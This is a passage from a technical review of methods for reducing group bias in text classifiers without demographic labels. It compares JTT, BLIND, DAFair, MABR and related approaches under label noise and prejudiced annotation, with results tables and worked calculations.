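Developers always have task labels, so they can check whether a model does badly on one class even if they cannot check groups. Yang and colleagues compared several rules that use this kind of check to decide when to stop training. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to an oracle that always stopped at the best point, averaged over six datasets, two of them text.

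| Stop training at | Loss on CivilComments (points) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Highest F1 score on the worst class | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Highest AUROC (how well scores separate the classes) | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 13.7 | 15.0 |

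Worst-class accuracy did best on average. In Yang and colleagues' wider comparison, which also covered the choice of other settings, using it instead of group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average across methods. They conclude that group labels may be unnecessary for validation if developers choose a good metric. But the average loss can be small even when one method loses a lot, as JTT did on CivilComments. Results also varied widely from model to model, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points for worst-class accuracy on CivilComments.

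Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, used a similar rule for a variant of JTT called BAM. During the first round of training, BAM adds an adjustable correction bᵢ to the network's output for each example:

loss = ℓ(f(xᵢ) + λ·bᵢ, yᵢ)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Because bᵢ applies to only one example, it can fit that example's label without the network learning anything general. This matters most for hard examples, which the network would learn slowly. When the first round ends, BAM drops the corrections and collects the examples the network misclassifies, which should now include more of those that contradict the shortcut. It then continues training the same network with extra copies of the misclassified examples.

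To choose a stopping point without group labels, Li and colleagues average the accuracy differences between every pair of classes. For three classes with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 60%, the differences are 5, 20 and 15 points, which average 13.3. They stop training where this average is smallest. They report little or no loss in worst-group accuracy from using this rule instead of group labels.

They also proved that if the accuracies of any two groups differ by at most ε, the average class difference is at most ε. A small class difference is therefore necessary for small group gaps, but it isn't sufficient. In the 70% version of the tweet data, a program that used only dialect would be right on 70% of the tweets in each mood, so the class difference would be zero. But the program would misclassify every tweet that contradicts the shortcut.

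Selecting by worst-class accuracy would also fail here. On validation data with the same skew, the dialect program would score 70% and be chosen over a classifier that was right on 68% of every group. Class-based rules work best when the groups with low accuracy belong to a rare or difficult class, as they mostly do on CivilComments. These rules may miss a shortcut that harms different groups in different classes.

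A drop in accuracy on a rare group within a large class is also easy to miss. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, so a 10-point fall in the share of female surgeons correctly classified would lower accuracy on all surgeons by only about 1.5 points.

### Estimated groups and confidence

Some researchers estimate the groups and then tune as if the estimates were real labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) does this for several of its comparison methods on tabular data, using worst-group accuracy over estimated groups when the true groups are missing. If the estimates don't separate out a disadvantaged group, the validation score will not show that the model performs badly on it.

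*Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) chooses a classifier separately for each input. A classifier that uses a shortcut may do better on some inputs and one that avoids it on others, so the method uses their confidence to decide between them. On four datasets, its average regret, a measure of how far it fell short of the best choice, was 2% to 5% lower than that of earlier methods. The researchers suggest that it could also help choose settings for an unlabelled test set. But this depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, and a classifier that relies on dialect could be very confident about the tweets for which dialect is misleading.

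### Getting more from a labelled set

Developers who do have a group-labelled validation set can use it for more than tuning. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves several versions of the encoder during training, then uses deep feature reweighting (DFR) to retrain the output layer for each version on the validation data. It keeps the encoder and output layer that together give the highest worst-group accuracy. ProME needs no group labels to train the encoder, but it uses them to fit and tune the output layer and to choose the final model.

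Refitting the output layer makes the earlier settings less important. Across four ways of training the encoder, the range in worst-group accuracy fell from 10 points to 0.3 on CivilComments after refitting, and from 12.2 points to 1.3 on Waterbirds. ProME reached 78.7% on CivilComments, compared with 69.3% for JTT, although the JTT figure comes from an earlier study with a different set-up. The final ranking uses the same validation examples as the fitting, which could favour an output layer that has overfitted to them.

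*ProME* also compares published results, sorted by how much group information each method uses. Only two methods, standard training and XRM combined with group DRO, use none, even for tuning. The latter infers the groups and reaches 72.2% on CivilComments, more than JTT reached using group labels. JTT is therefore no longer the obvious choice even for developers who have no group labels, though differences in set-up again limit the comparison.

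### Whether developers can get the labels

A group-labelled set is easier to build when the labels describe the people a text is about than when they describe its author. Raters can usually tell from the text which groups a comment mentions, or the gender of a biography's subject. The race or dialect of a tweet's author is much harder to find out, and asking people directly may not produce a representative sample.

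In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang and colleagues note that some job applicants withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other gender because they fear discrimination. A validation set limited to people who disclose their gender could therefore under-represent those most at risk, such as women applying for jobs held mainly by men.

The law also restricts what data organisations may collect. The survey gives the example of US lending, where regulators expect creditors to be fair without collecting or using data on an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender is not on this list, but the GDPR's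 general rules on personal data still cover it.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary comment moderation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, so the version now in force may differ.

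Legal limits only partly explain why demographic labels are missing. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) point out in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* that organisations often avoid collecting sensitive data because they are worried or mistaken about whether they may legally use it to audit their systems. In such cases, legal advice might improve fairness more than a training method that works without labels.

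They also point out that some debiasing methods change a person's classification according to a protected attribute, which is unlawful in the UK except in special cases. JTT and BLIND do not use protected attributes to classify people or to weight training examples, so they may be easier to defend on this point. But tuning JTT with group labels still involves processing sensitive data.

It is unclear how much this research has affected working systems. Waller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether organisations were using bias mitigation methods in any real-world setting. Their paper critiques the methods and did not survey companies, so it cannot show that nobody uses them. The JTT and BLIND experiments described so far all used research datasets, so they do not show how either method performs in a working product.

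### Checking a debiased model

Orgad and Belinkov warn that using BLIND could create a false sense of confidence. Any debiasing method carries this risk, but they consider it greater here because developers without demographic labels may find it harder to discover the remaining bias. They advise developers to identify the harms that users might experience, choose fairness metrics to match, and collect a small validation set with demographic labels to check the results. Waller and colleagues similarly worry that organisations might cite published results, which can change with the dataset, the model or the metric, to justify deploying a system that still discriminates.

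A small labelled set can reveal a large gap but not a small improvement. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' surgeon example, the gap was 16.5 points. With 100 surgeons of each gender, the margin of error would be about 13 points, which is small enough to show that men have an advantage. BLIND reduced BERT's dialect gap by only 2.7 points. Measuring the gap to within 2.7 points would take about 1,700 tweets for each combination of dialect and mood, or nearly 7,000 labelled tweets. Comparing the old and new models on the same tweets could reduce that number, but a few hundred labels would probably not be enough to tell whether BLIND had helped.

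## Tests with wrong or prejudiced labels

JTT and BLIND depend on correct task labels. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction looks like a mistake, and either method may give extra weight to an example that should be ignored. *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that up to 40% of the labels in human-labelled image datasets can be wrong. Some labelling errors are random, but others follow a prejudice, as when raters mistake a dialect for rudeness. A model that repeats the prejudice then counts as correct.

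### How random errors fill the error set

In the earlier two-group example, the first model misclassifies 40 of 100 minority examples and 45 of the other 900, so the minority accounts for 47% of the mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, 10% of the labels flip at random, and the model's predictions stay the same.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes with a correct label | 36 | 40.5 |
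| Correct predictions with a wrong label | 6 | 85.5 |
| Apparent mistakes | 42 | 126 |

The minority's share of the apparent mistakes falls to 42 out of 168, or 25%. More than half of the apparent mistakes are now correct predictions on mislabeled examples. Most of these come from the majority, because it is larger and the model is usually right about it. Another 8.5 real mistakes are not counted because the wrong label matches the wrong prediction.

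In general, if a group has a true error rate a and a share p of the labels flip, its apparent error rate is

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

As label noise rises, the apparent error rates of all groups move towards 50%. The minority's share of the apparent mistakes falls from 18% at 20% noise to 14% at 30% noise, not far above its 10% share of the data.

### JTT with wrong labels

JTT copies the mislabelled examples along with the model's real mistakes. With λ = 6, this raises the share of wrong labels in the training data from 10% to 30%.

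The damage can go further than dilution. Take a large set of similar examples that the first model classifies correctly, a share p of which have the wrong label. After copying, the wrong labels have a total weight of λp and the right ones 1 − p. The wrong labels therefore outweigh the right ones when

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

When the label noise rate exceeds a threshold that depends on λ, the second model can lower its loss by learning the opposite of the right answer. The threshold is 14% for λ = 6, which Liu and colleagues used on text, and about 1% for λ = 100, which they used on Waterbirds.

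If the first model memorises a wrong label, its prediction matches that label and the example stays out of JTT's error set. Training the first model for longer would therefore keep more wrong labels out of the set, but it would also remove the minority examples that JTT is meant to find.

### BLIND with wrong labels

BLIND's success detector doesn't receive the task label, so it cannot learn to predict a random labelling error. Suppose the main model correctly classifies 100 similar tweets, 10 of which are mislabelled. Training counts 90 of the predictions as successes and 10 as failures, so a well-calibrated detector gives each tweet a 0.9 probability of success.

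With γ = 1, the 90 correctly labelled tweets have a weight of 0.1 each and the ten mislabelled ones 0.9 each. Each group's weights total 9, so the model no longer learns anything about the right answer from these tweets. With γ = 2, the correctly labelled tweets total 0.9 and the mislabelled ones 8.1. The two groups cancel out when γ/t is 1, and the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones only when γ/t is higher, so raising the temperature t helps.

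Unlike JTT's copies, these weights can adjust if the model starts to misclassify the tweets, because the detector's predicted probability of success then falls. When it reaches 0.5, every tweet has the same weight, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones again. DFL-demog avoids the problem because its weights don't depend on the task label.

Orgad and Belinkov tested BLIND on tweets whose mood labels came from emojis. Some of these labels must have been wrong, but the researchers did not vary how many, so it is unknown how much wrong labels affect BLIND in practice.

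### Random noise in image data

Oh and colleagues flipped training labels at random in two image datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% noise | Waterbirds, 30% noise | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% noise | CelebA, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
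| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With 10% noise, JTT did worse than standard training on Waterbirds but far better on CelebA. With 20% noise, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so the second model had mostly learned the reverse of the task, as the calculation predicts. With 10% noise, JTT averaged 67%, which is higher than the calculation predicts, perhaps because the first model had memorised some of the wrong labels.

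Oh and colleagues' own method, END (entropy-based debiasing), follows the same two steps as JTT but copies the examples the first model is most uncertain about. Uncertainty depends only on the predicted probabilities, so an example that the model classifies confidently isn't copied, even if its label contradicts the prediction. Oh and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that high-loss examples are more likely than others to have wrong labels, but highly uncertain examples are not.

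The proof doesn't cover a network that memorises its training data, so END trains its first model with a loss that resists wrong labels and a penalty on overconfidence. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, minority examples made up as much as 30% of the copied set, compared with 5% of the training data. However, END scored slightly lower than JTT on clean Waterbirds images.

In another test, with naturally occurring noise, a model predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Copying the examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.86 to 1.20 on one dataset. END lowered the error to 0.79, but that improvement is within the variation between runs.

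### Random noise in online comments

Two later studies corrupted the labels of CivilComments. The first used RAD (regularized annotation of domains), which is close to a last-layer version of JTT. RAD trains a linear classifier on a model's frozen representations, with a penalty so strong that the classifier can use only a few features. RAD then retrains the model's output layer, giving extra weight to the examples that the classifier got wrong.

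Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, added a step that cleans the labels first. It gives each example the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the representation space. This works if the classes form separate clusters, because most of a mislabelled example's neighbours will then have the right label. They tested the cleaning step with RAD (kNN-RAD) and also ran the version of SELF that selects the model's worst mistakes.

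The second study, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, introduced POTER, which does not use a model's mistakes at all. It starts from a reference set of validation examples in which the groups are balanced, or in which only the minority groups appear. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one set of examples into another, where moving an example costs more the further it has to go. POTER calculates a value f for each training example, which measures how much this cost would rise if the example had more weight. It then gives the example a weight proportional to

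exp(−f / τ)

where τ controls how much the weights differ. POTER compares each example only with reference examples that have the same label. A photograph of a landbird mislabelled "waterbird" is far from the real waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets little weight.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments at different noise rates. The first four rows come from Stromberg and colleagues and the last four from Jo and colleagues. The two sets are not comparable because Jo and colleagues scored all 16 groups.

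| Groups | Method | Use of group labels | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Group reweighting | Training | 80.3% | 80.0% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| 4 | RAD | Choosing settings | 81.0% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% |
| 4 | SELF | Choosing settings | 60.6% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| 4 | kNN-RAD | Choosing settings | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| 16 | Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
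| 16 | AFR | Choosing settings | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 16 | kNN-RAD | Choosing settings | 69.6% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| 16 | POTER | Setting weights and choosing settings | 71.0% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

RAD lost only 3.5 points as label noise rose to 20%, then another 23 at 30%. On CelebA, it fell from 81.8% at 10% noise to zero at 20%. One would expect sudden drops like these if wrong labels begin to outweigh correct ones at some threshold.

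AFR also gives more weight to mistakes, yet it lost less than 3 points. Jo and colleagues explain that weighting mistakes heavily lowers validation performance when labels are noisy, so tuning selects nearly equal weights. AFR then does little except balance the classes, which is most of what CivilComments requires. Jo and colleagues did not run standard training or plain class balancing on the noisy comments, so it isn't clear that any of the four methods they compared beats correcting for the rarity of toxic comments alone.

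Group DRO lost 19 points even though it had the true groups, because it weights groups by their losses, and wrong labels distort those losses. Group reweighting, which sets its weights in advance from the group sizes, lost about one point. A method that relies on the loss can therefore be vulnerable to label noise even when it has group labels.

None of these three studies tested JTT on text, and none tested BLIND.

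### The clean model behind label cleaning

Stromberg and colleagues took their representations from a model trained on clean labels and added noise only to the data used to retrain the output layer. A developer with noisy labels would usually have trained the whole model on them. When Jo and colleagues added noise to the full training process, kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise was 68.9%, compared with 86.9% in the original paper. POTER reached 85.3% under the same conditions.

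Jo and colleagues also tested label noise that affects only the minority groups. On Waterbirds, when the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, kNN-RAD fell from 88.1% to 7.5% and POTER fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. A vote among neighbours can correct a few scattered errors, but if most labels in a small group are wrong, the vote keeps the errors. Prejudiced labels are more like this noise than like random flips, but they tested it only on images.

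POTER's advantage depends on its reference set. Jo and colleagues assume that the set's labels are correct, but when they flipped 30% of them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 82.5%. A reference set of about 60 images gave 89.8%, close to the 90.9% for the full set.

A version that uses no group labels, even for choosing settings, reached 89.3%. But the Waterbirds validation set contains equal numbers of each bird type on land and on water. A developer who collected validation comments at random would not have that balance.

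### Wrong group labels

Errors in the demographic labels favour JTT and BLIND in the comparison, because they harm methods that use those labels and leave JTT's and BLIND's training weights unchanged. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RAD, proves for a simplified model that the benefit of balancing groups shrinks steadily as more group labels are wrong, until the result is no better than standard training.

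Label errors affect small groups most. Suppose each of two minority groups makes up 2% of the data, and 5% of the attribute labels are wrong. Their formulas imply that only 44% of the examples labelled as minority belong there. Discarding data until all four labelled groups are the same size would leave each minority group with 11% of the remaining data instead of 25%. In the paper's experiments, RAD outperformed methods that use group labels even when only 5% of those labels were wrong.

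This supports learning from the model's mistakes when the alternative is to guess people's race or dialect. It applies less to tuning, because Stromberg and colleagues still used a small set with correct group labels to choose settings.

### Dialect and offensiveness

The labels in many datasets of abusive language are biased against African-American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of crowd-labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used Blodgett and colleagues' model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African-American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

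Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. Of the tweets in the first collection that raters had not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African-American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African-American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), so comparing accuracy alone would suggest that it served white-aligned English worse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

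A correlation alone doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. When raters had no information about dialect, they marked tweets in African-American English as possibly offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% when raters saw the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when the researchers asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But raters labeled the same words differently depending on what they knew about the speaker, so the labels reflect more than the text.

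### What a mistake-based method does with prejudice

If raters label every tweet with a certain harmless slang word as offensive, a model that learns this makes no apparent mistakes on those tweets, so JTT doesn't copy any of them. BLIND may easily predict the model's success on the tweets and lower their weight, but they all still have the same wrong label.

Inconsistently prejudiced labels can be worse than consistently prejudiced ones. Suppose the model can't distinguish between 100 harmless tweets in African-American English, and raters have labelled 40 of them offensive. A first model that passes all 100 makes 40 apparent mistakes. With λ = 6, JTT includes each of these six times in its new training set, which then has 240 entries labelled offensive and 60 labelled harmless. The second model therefore learns to flag tweets that the first one correctly passed. BLIND also pushes the model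 toward flagging them when γ/t is above 1.

If raters had labelled 60 of the 100 tweets as offensive, the first model would flag all 100. Its apparent mistakes would be the 40 correctly labelled tweets, and copying those tweets would counteract the prejudice. Neither method can distinguish these two cases.

### Automated debiasing on prejudiced labels

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested relatives of JTT and BLIND on data of this kind. They took 86,000 tweets from the larger collection, merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class, and trained RoBERTa models on them. They compared several approaches:

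- DataMaps tracks the model's confidence in each example's label during training and keeps a third of the data. The hard subset contains examples with persistently low confidence, much like JTT's error set.
- AFLite discards examples that simple linear classifiers get right, which resembles BLIND's treatment of predictable successes.
- The dialect ensemble trains the main model alongside one that has only the estimated dialect, so it needs to know the bias in advance.

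The first test of bias measured the false positive rate, which is the share of tweets the model flagged among those in African-American English that raters had labelled non-toxic. The second compared how often the model flagged tweets by white and African American users who had reported their own race. The second test doesn't need toxicity labels, but it assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

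| Training data or method | False positive rate, African-American English | White authors flagged | African American authors flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, standard training | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Dialect ensemble | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, hard third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
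| DataMaps, easy third | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Training on the hard third lowered the false positive rate by 3 points and slightly raised the F1 score for the toxic class. But the difference between white and African American authors barely changed, and training on a random third did slightly better on that measure. The false positive rate is based on the raters' labels, so it excludes harmless tweets that the raters labeled toxic. AFLite reduced the difference between the two groups but did not change the false positive rate.

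Correcting the labels worked better on both measures. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a tweet should have the same label in African-American English as in white-aligned English. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from the first dialect into the second, and changed the label to non-toxic if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

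The F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels contain the same prejudice as the training labels, so part of this drop may come from the model no longer reproducing that prejudice. Prejudiced labels also affect the usual way of tuning JTT, which is to choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The group labels identify which tweets are in African-American English, but if the toxicity labels are prejudiced, this method can favour a model that agrees with the raters' prejudice.

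Zhou and colleagues warn against using their relabelling procedure in real systems, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African-American English and can itself produce toxic text. They recommend having people rewrite the tweets and using raters who speak the dialect. The procedure also relies on an estimate of each tweet's dialect, so it still needs demographic information.

### Prejudiced scores and text embeddings

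In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much of a known prejudice a model inherits. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points. The models predicted these altered scores from embeddings, which are numerical representations of the application documents, similar to BERT's vectors.

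The researchers did not give the models the applicants' gender, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. To measure bias, they changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and compared the predicted scores. Their formula for the average advantage of the male version is

baseline bias + 2b × (rise in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

The baseline was −0.67 points, and the rise in probability was 0.912. At b = 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points on a scale from 4 to 20. The share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to almost zero.

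The baseline also shows that models can be biased without prejudiced labels. Models trained on the original scores slightly favoured women, and Isley and colleagues suggest that they used gender as a proxy for relevant information missing from the embeddings.

Their remedy changes the model's inputs. Experts write hundreds of criteria, such as past coursework and the strength of recommendation letters, and a language model scores each application on them. A simple model then predicts the admissions score from these ratings alone. This reduced the disparities between groups and improved the quality of the selected applicants, as measured by the original scores. Scrubbing the documents was less reliable because it again left traces of gender. Writing the criteria takes expert effort, but it lets developers leave out information that should not affect the decision, which reweighting the same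 prejudiced scores cannot do.

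## Comparisons with other substitutes for demographic labels

A model's mistakes contain only indirect information about the people concerned. Other substitutes for demographic labels, such as a written description of each group, a person's name, or what people write about themselves, contain more. Few studies have compared these substitutes with JTT or BLIND on the same data.

### Prototype sentences

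Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) introduced DAFair (demographics-agnostic fairness) in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*. DAFair replaces demographic labels with prototype sentences that describe each group. For biographies, one pair is "This is a biography about a male" and the same sentence with "female". ChatGPT wrote ten such pairs for each task. DAFair then adds four steps to standard fine-tuning.

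1. The encoder converts the prototype sentences into vectors. It repeats this every 200 batches, because the encoder itself keeps changing.
2. For each training text, the program takes four of the ten pairs at random and computes the dot product of the text's vector with both vectors in each pair.
3. The softmax function turns each pair of dot products into two shares that sum to one.
4. The program measures how far the shares are from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

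The loss is

cross-entropy + λ · Σ over pairs KL(shares, even split)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single pair, shares of 50/50 cost nothing, 80/20 costs 0.19 and 90/10 costs 0.37. DAFair penalises every text that resembles one group more than the other, whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

The two shares are equal when the text's vector is at right angles to the difference between the two prototype vectors. Each pair therefore blocks only one of the 768 directions in BERT's representation, and information about gender can remain in the others without penalty. More pairs helped a little; on the biographies, the TPR gap fell from 14.7 points to 13.1 with one pair and to 12.2 with eight.

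For tweets, the prototypes are sentences in standard English that mention a Black or white writer or name a dialect. The method works only if the encoder represents these descriptions similarly to real tweets in African-American English, and the researchers did not test this separately.

Developers can also specify the bias with a list of words. Panda, Kobren and colleagues introduced D-Bias in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*. During fine-tuning, D-Bias weakens the influence of identity words and of other words that often occur near them. It finds these other words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. D-Bias could therefore catch some of the words that scrubbing misses, such as "husband", without anyone listing them all.

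### DAFair against JTT and BLIND

Iskander and colleagues reran JTT and BLIND on the tweets and biographies that Orgad and Belinkov used. The table gives the results for BERT in percentages, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Occupation, accuracy | Occupation, TPR gap | Sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment, TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.4 ± 0.1 | 14.7 ± 0.5 | 79.2 ± 0.2 | 25.3 ± 0.8 |
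| JTT | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 14.2 ± 1.1 | 78.1 ± 1.2 | 23.7 ± 1.9 |
| BLIND | 82.5 ± 0.2 | 13.8 ± 1.2 | 76.5 ± 0.7 | 22.7 ± 2.4 |
| DAFair | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 12.3 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 1.2 | 21.7 ± 0.8 |

DAFair clearly narrowed the gap on both tasks, with reductions of 2.4 and 3.6 points that are at least seven times their standard errors. On occupations, JTT's reduction of 0.5 points and BLIND's of 0.9 could easily be due to chance. On sentiment, BLIND's reduction of 2.7 points is borderline.

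DAFair's lead over BLIND is less certain than its lead over standard training. On occupations, the lead is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.5, which is borderline evidence with so few runs. On sentiment, it is 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.1, so the two methods are indistinguishable.

DAFair, JTT and BLIND may have narrowed the gap only by doing worse on the better-served dialect. If the test tweets are balanced by dialect and the two moods have similar gaps, the earlier calculation gives a recognition rate for the worse-served dialect of about 66.5% with standard training, 66.3% with DAFair, 66.2% with JTT and 65.1% with BLIND.

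The choice of metric also changes the ranking. On sentiment with BERT, BLIND had the best scores for independence, separation and sufficiency. Its separation score was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for DAFair and 0.11 for standard training. These metrics follow a similar pattern to the TPR gap only in the occupation results, although the paper describes the similarity without that restriction. With DeBERTa, ranking the methods by TPR gap gives the same order as with BERT on both tasks.

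The rerun is not independent of BLIND, because Belinkov helped develop both BLIND and DAFair. The researchers used BLIND's published code but wrote their own version of JTT. They trained every model for one epoch, which may have limited JTT's effect. JTT narrowed the dialect gap by 1.7 points in the rerun, compared with 7.3 in Orgad and Belinkov's experiments.

Iskander and colleagues also tested how many demographic labels other methods need to outperform DAFair, which uses none. They gave INLP, RLACE and a related method labels for only part of the training data. These methods left a larger gap than DAFair did when they had up to 100 labelled tweets or 1,000 labelled biographies, but a smaller gap when they had 1,000 tweets or 100,000 biographies. A developer who can label the dialect of about 1,000 tweets may therefore have little reason to use a substitute.

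### A different use of the failure signal

In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) of the University of Western Ontario tested JTT and BLIND. Like BLIND, their own method, multilayer adversarial bias removal (MABR), predicts the main model's success, but it doesn't reweight examples.

MABR attaches a detector to every layer of the encoder to predict whether the main model will classify an example correctly. It flags the examples for which a detector confidently predicts success, along with all the examples that the main model gets wrong. Adversarial training at each layer then uses this flag in place of a demographic label, training the encoder to produce representations that don't reveal whether an example was flagged.

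The next table gives the BERT results in percentages. Two rows are hybrids that Yin and colleagues built to separate how examples are found from how they are used.

| Method | Sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment, TPR gap | Occupation, accuracy | Occupation, TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.1 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 13.5 |
| JTT | 76.2 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 13.2 |
| BLIND | 75.9 | 20.2 | 82.6 | 13.6 |
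| JTT's mistakes with adversarial training | 76.8 | 17.3 | 85.5 | 12.9 |
| Success detectors with up-weighting | 76.6 | 16.8 | 85.6 | 13.1 |
| MABR | 76.6 | 13.7 | 85.7 | 10.1 |

JTT left a smaller gap than BLIND on both tasks, the opposite of their order in the DAFair study. However, the occupation results add little evidence, because the rows for BLIND and standard training may repeat published results. BLIND's accuracy of 0.826 and sufficiency of 1.097 match Orgad and Belinkov's figures exactly, as does standard training's sufficiency of 1.559. The sentiment figures differ from the published ones, but Yin and colleagues report no spread between runs. It is still unclear whether JTT or BLIND is better at narrowing gaps.

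The hybrids suggest that reweighting leaves part of the failure signal unused. Replacing JTT's extra copies with adversarial training narrowed the sentiment gap by another 1.8 points and slightly raised accuracy. MABR's gap of 13.7 points was close to the 14.0 that RLACE reached with demographic labels, and MABR was 2.7 points more accurate. If these results replicate, BLIND's modest performance may be due more to its reweighting than to its detector.

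### Neighbourhoods of mistakes

A cluster of mistakes among similar texts is a much more reliable clue to group membership than a single mistake. *Everybody Needs Good Neighbours* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) uses this idea to make substitute group labels. The method looks for neighbourhoods of similar examples that the model fits badly and others that it fits well. An existing debiasing method then treats the two kinds of neighbourhood as if they were demographic groups.

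The earlier two-group example shows why pooling neighbours can help. The model misclassifies 40% of the 100 minority examples and 5% of the other 900, so 47% of its mistakes are minority examples. Suppose each example has ten neighbours from its own group, mistakes are independent, and the method flags an example if the model misclassifies at least three of its neighbours. It would flag about 83 of the minority examples and 10 of the others, so 89% of the flagged examples would belong to the minority.

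Real neighbourhoods are unlikely to be so pure. If minority examples are scattered among majority ones, most of their neighbours come from the majority, and averaging hides the minority's high error rate. The method should work best for a group whose texts resemble one another, such as tweets in the same dialect. It should also be less sensitive than JTT to isolated labelling errors, since a few wrong labels rarely change a neighbourhood's average much. Prejudiced labels would still distort its results, because they affect many similar texts at once.

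Han and colleagues tested the method on five datasets that included both text and structured data. They report that the substitute labels correlated with the true demographic labels, that the method outperformed every unsupervised method they compared it with, and that it was competitive with leading methods that use demographic labels. These results support the view that the failure signal is more useful when it draws on similar examples.

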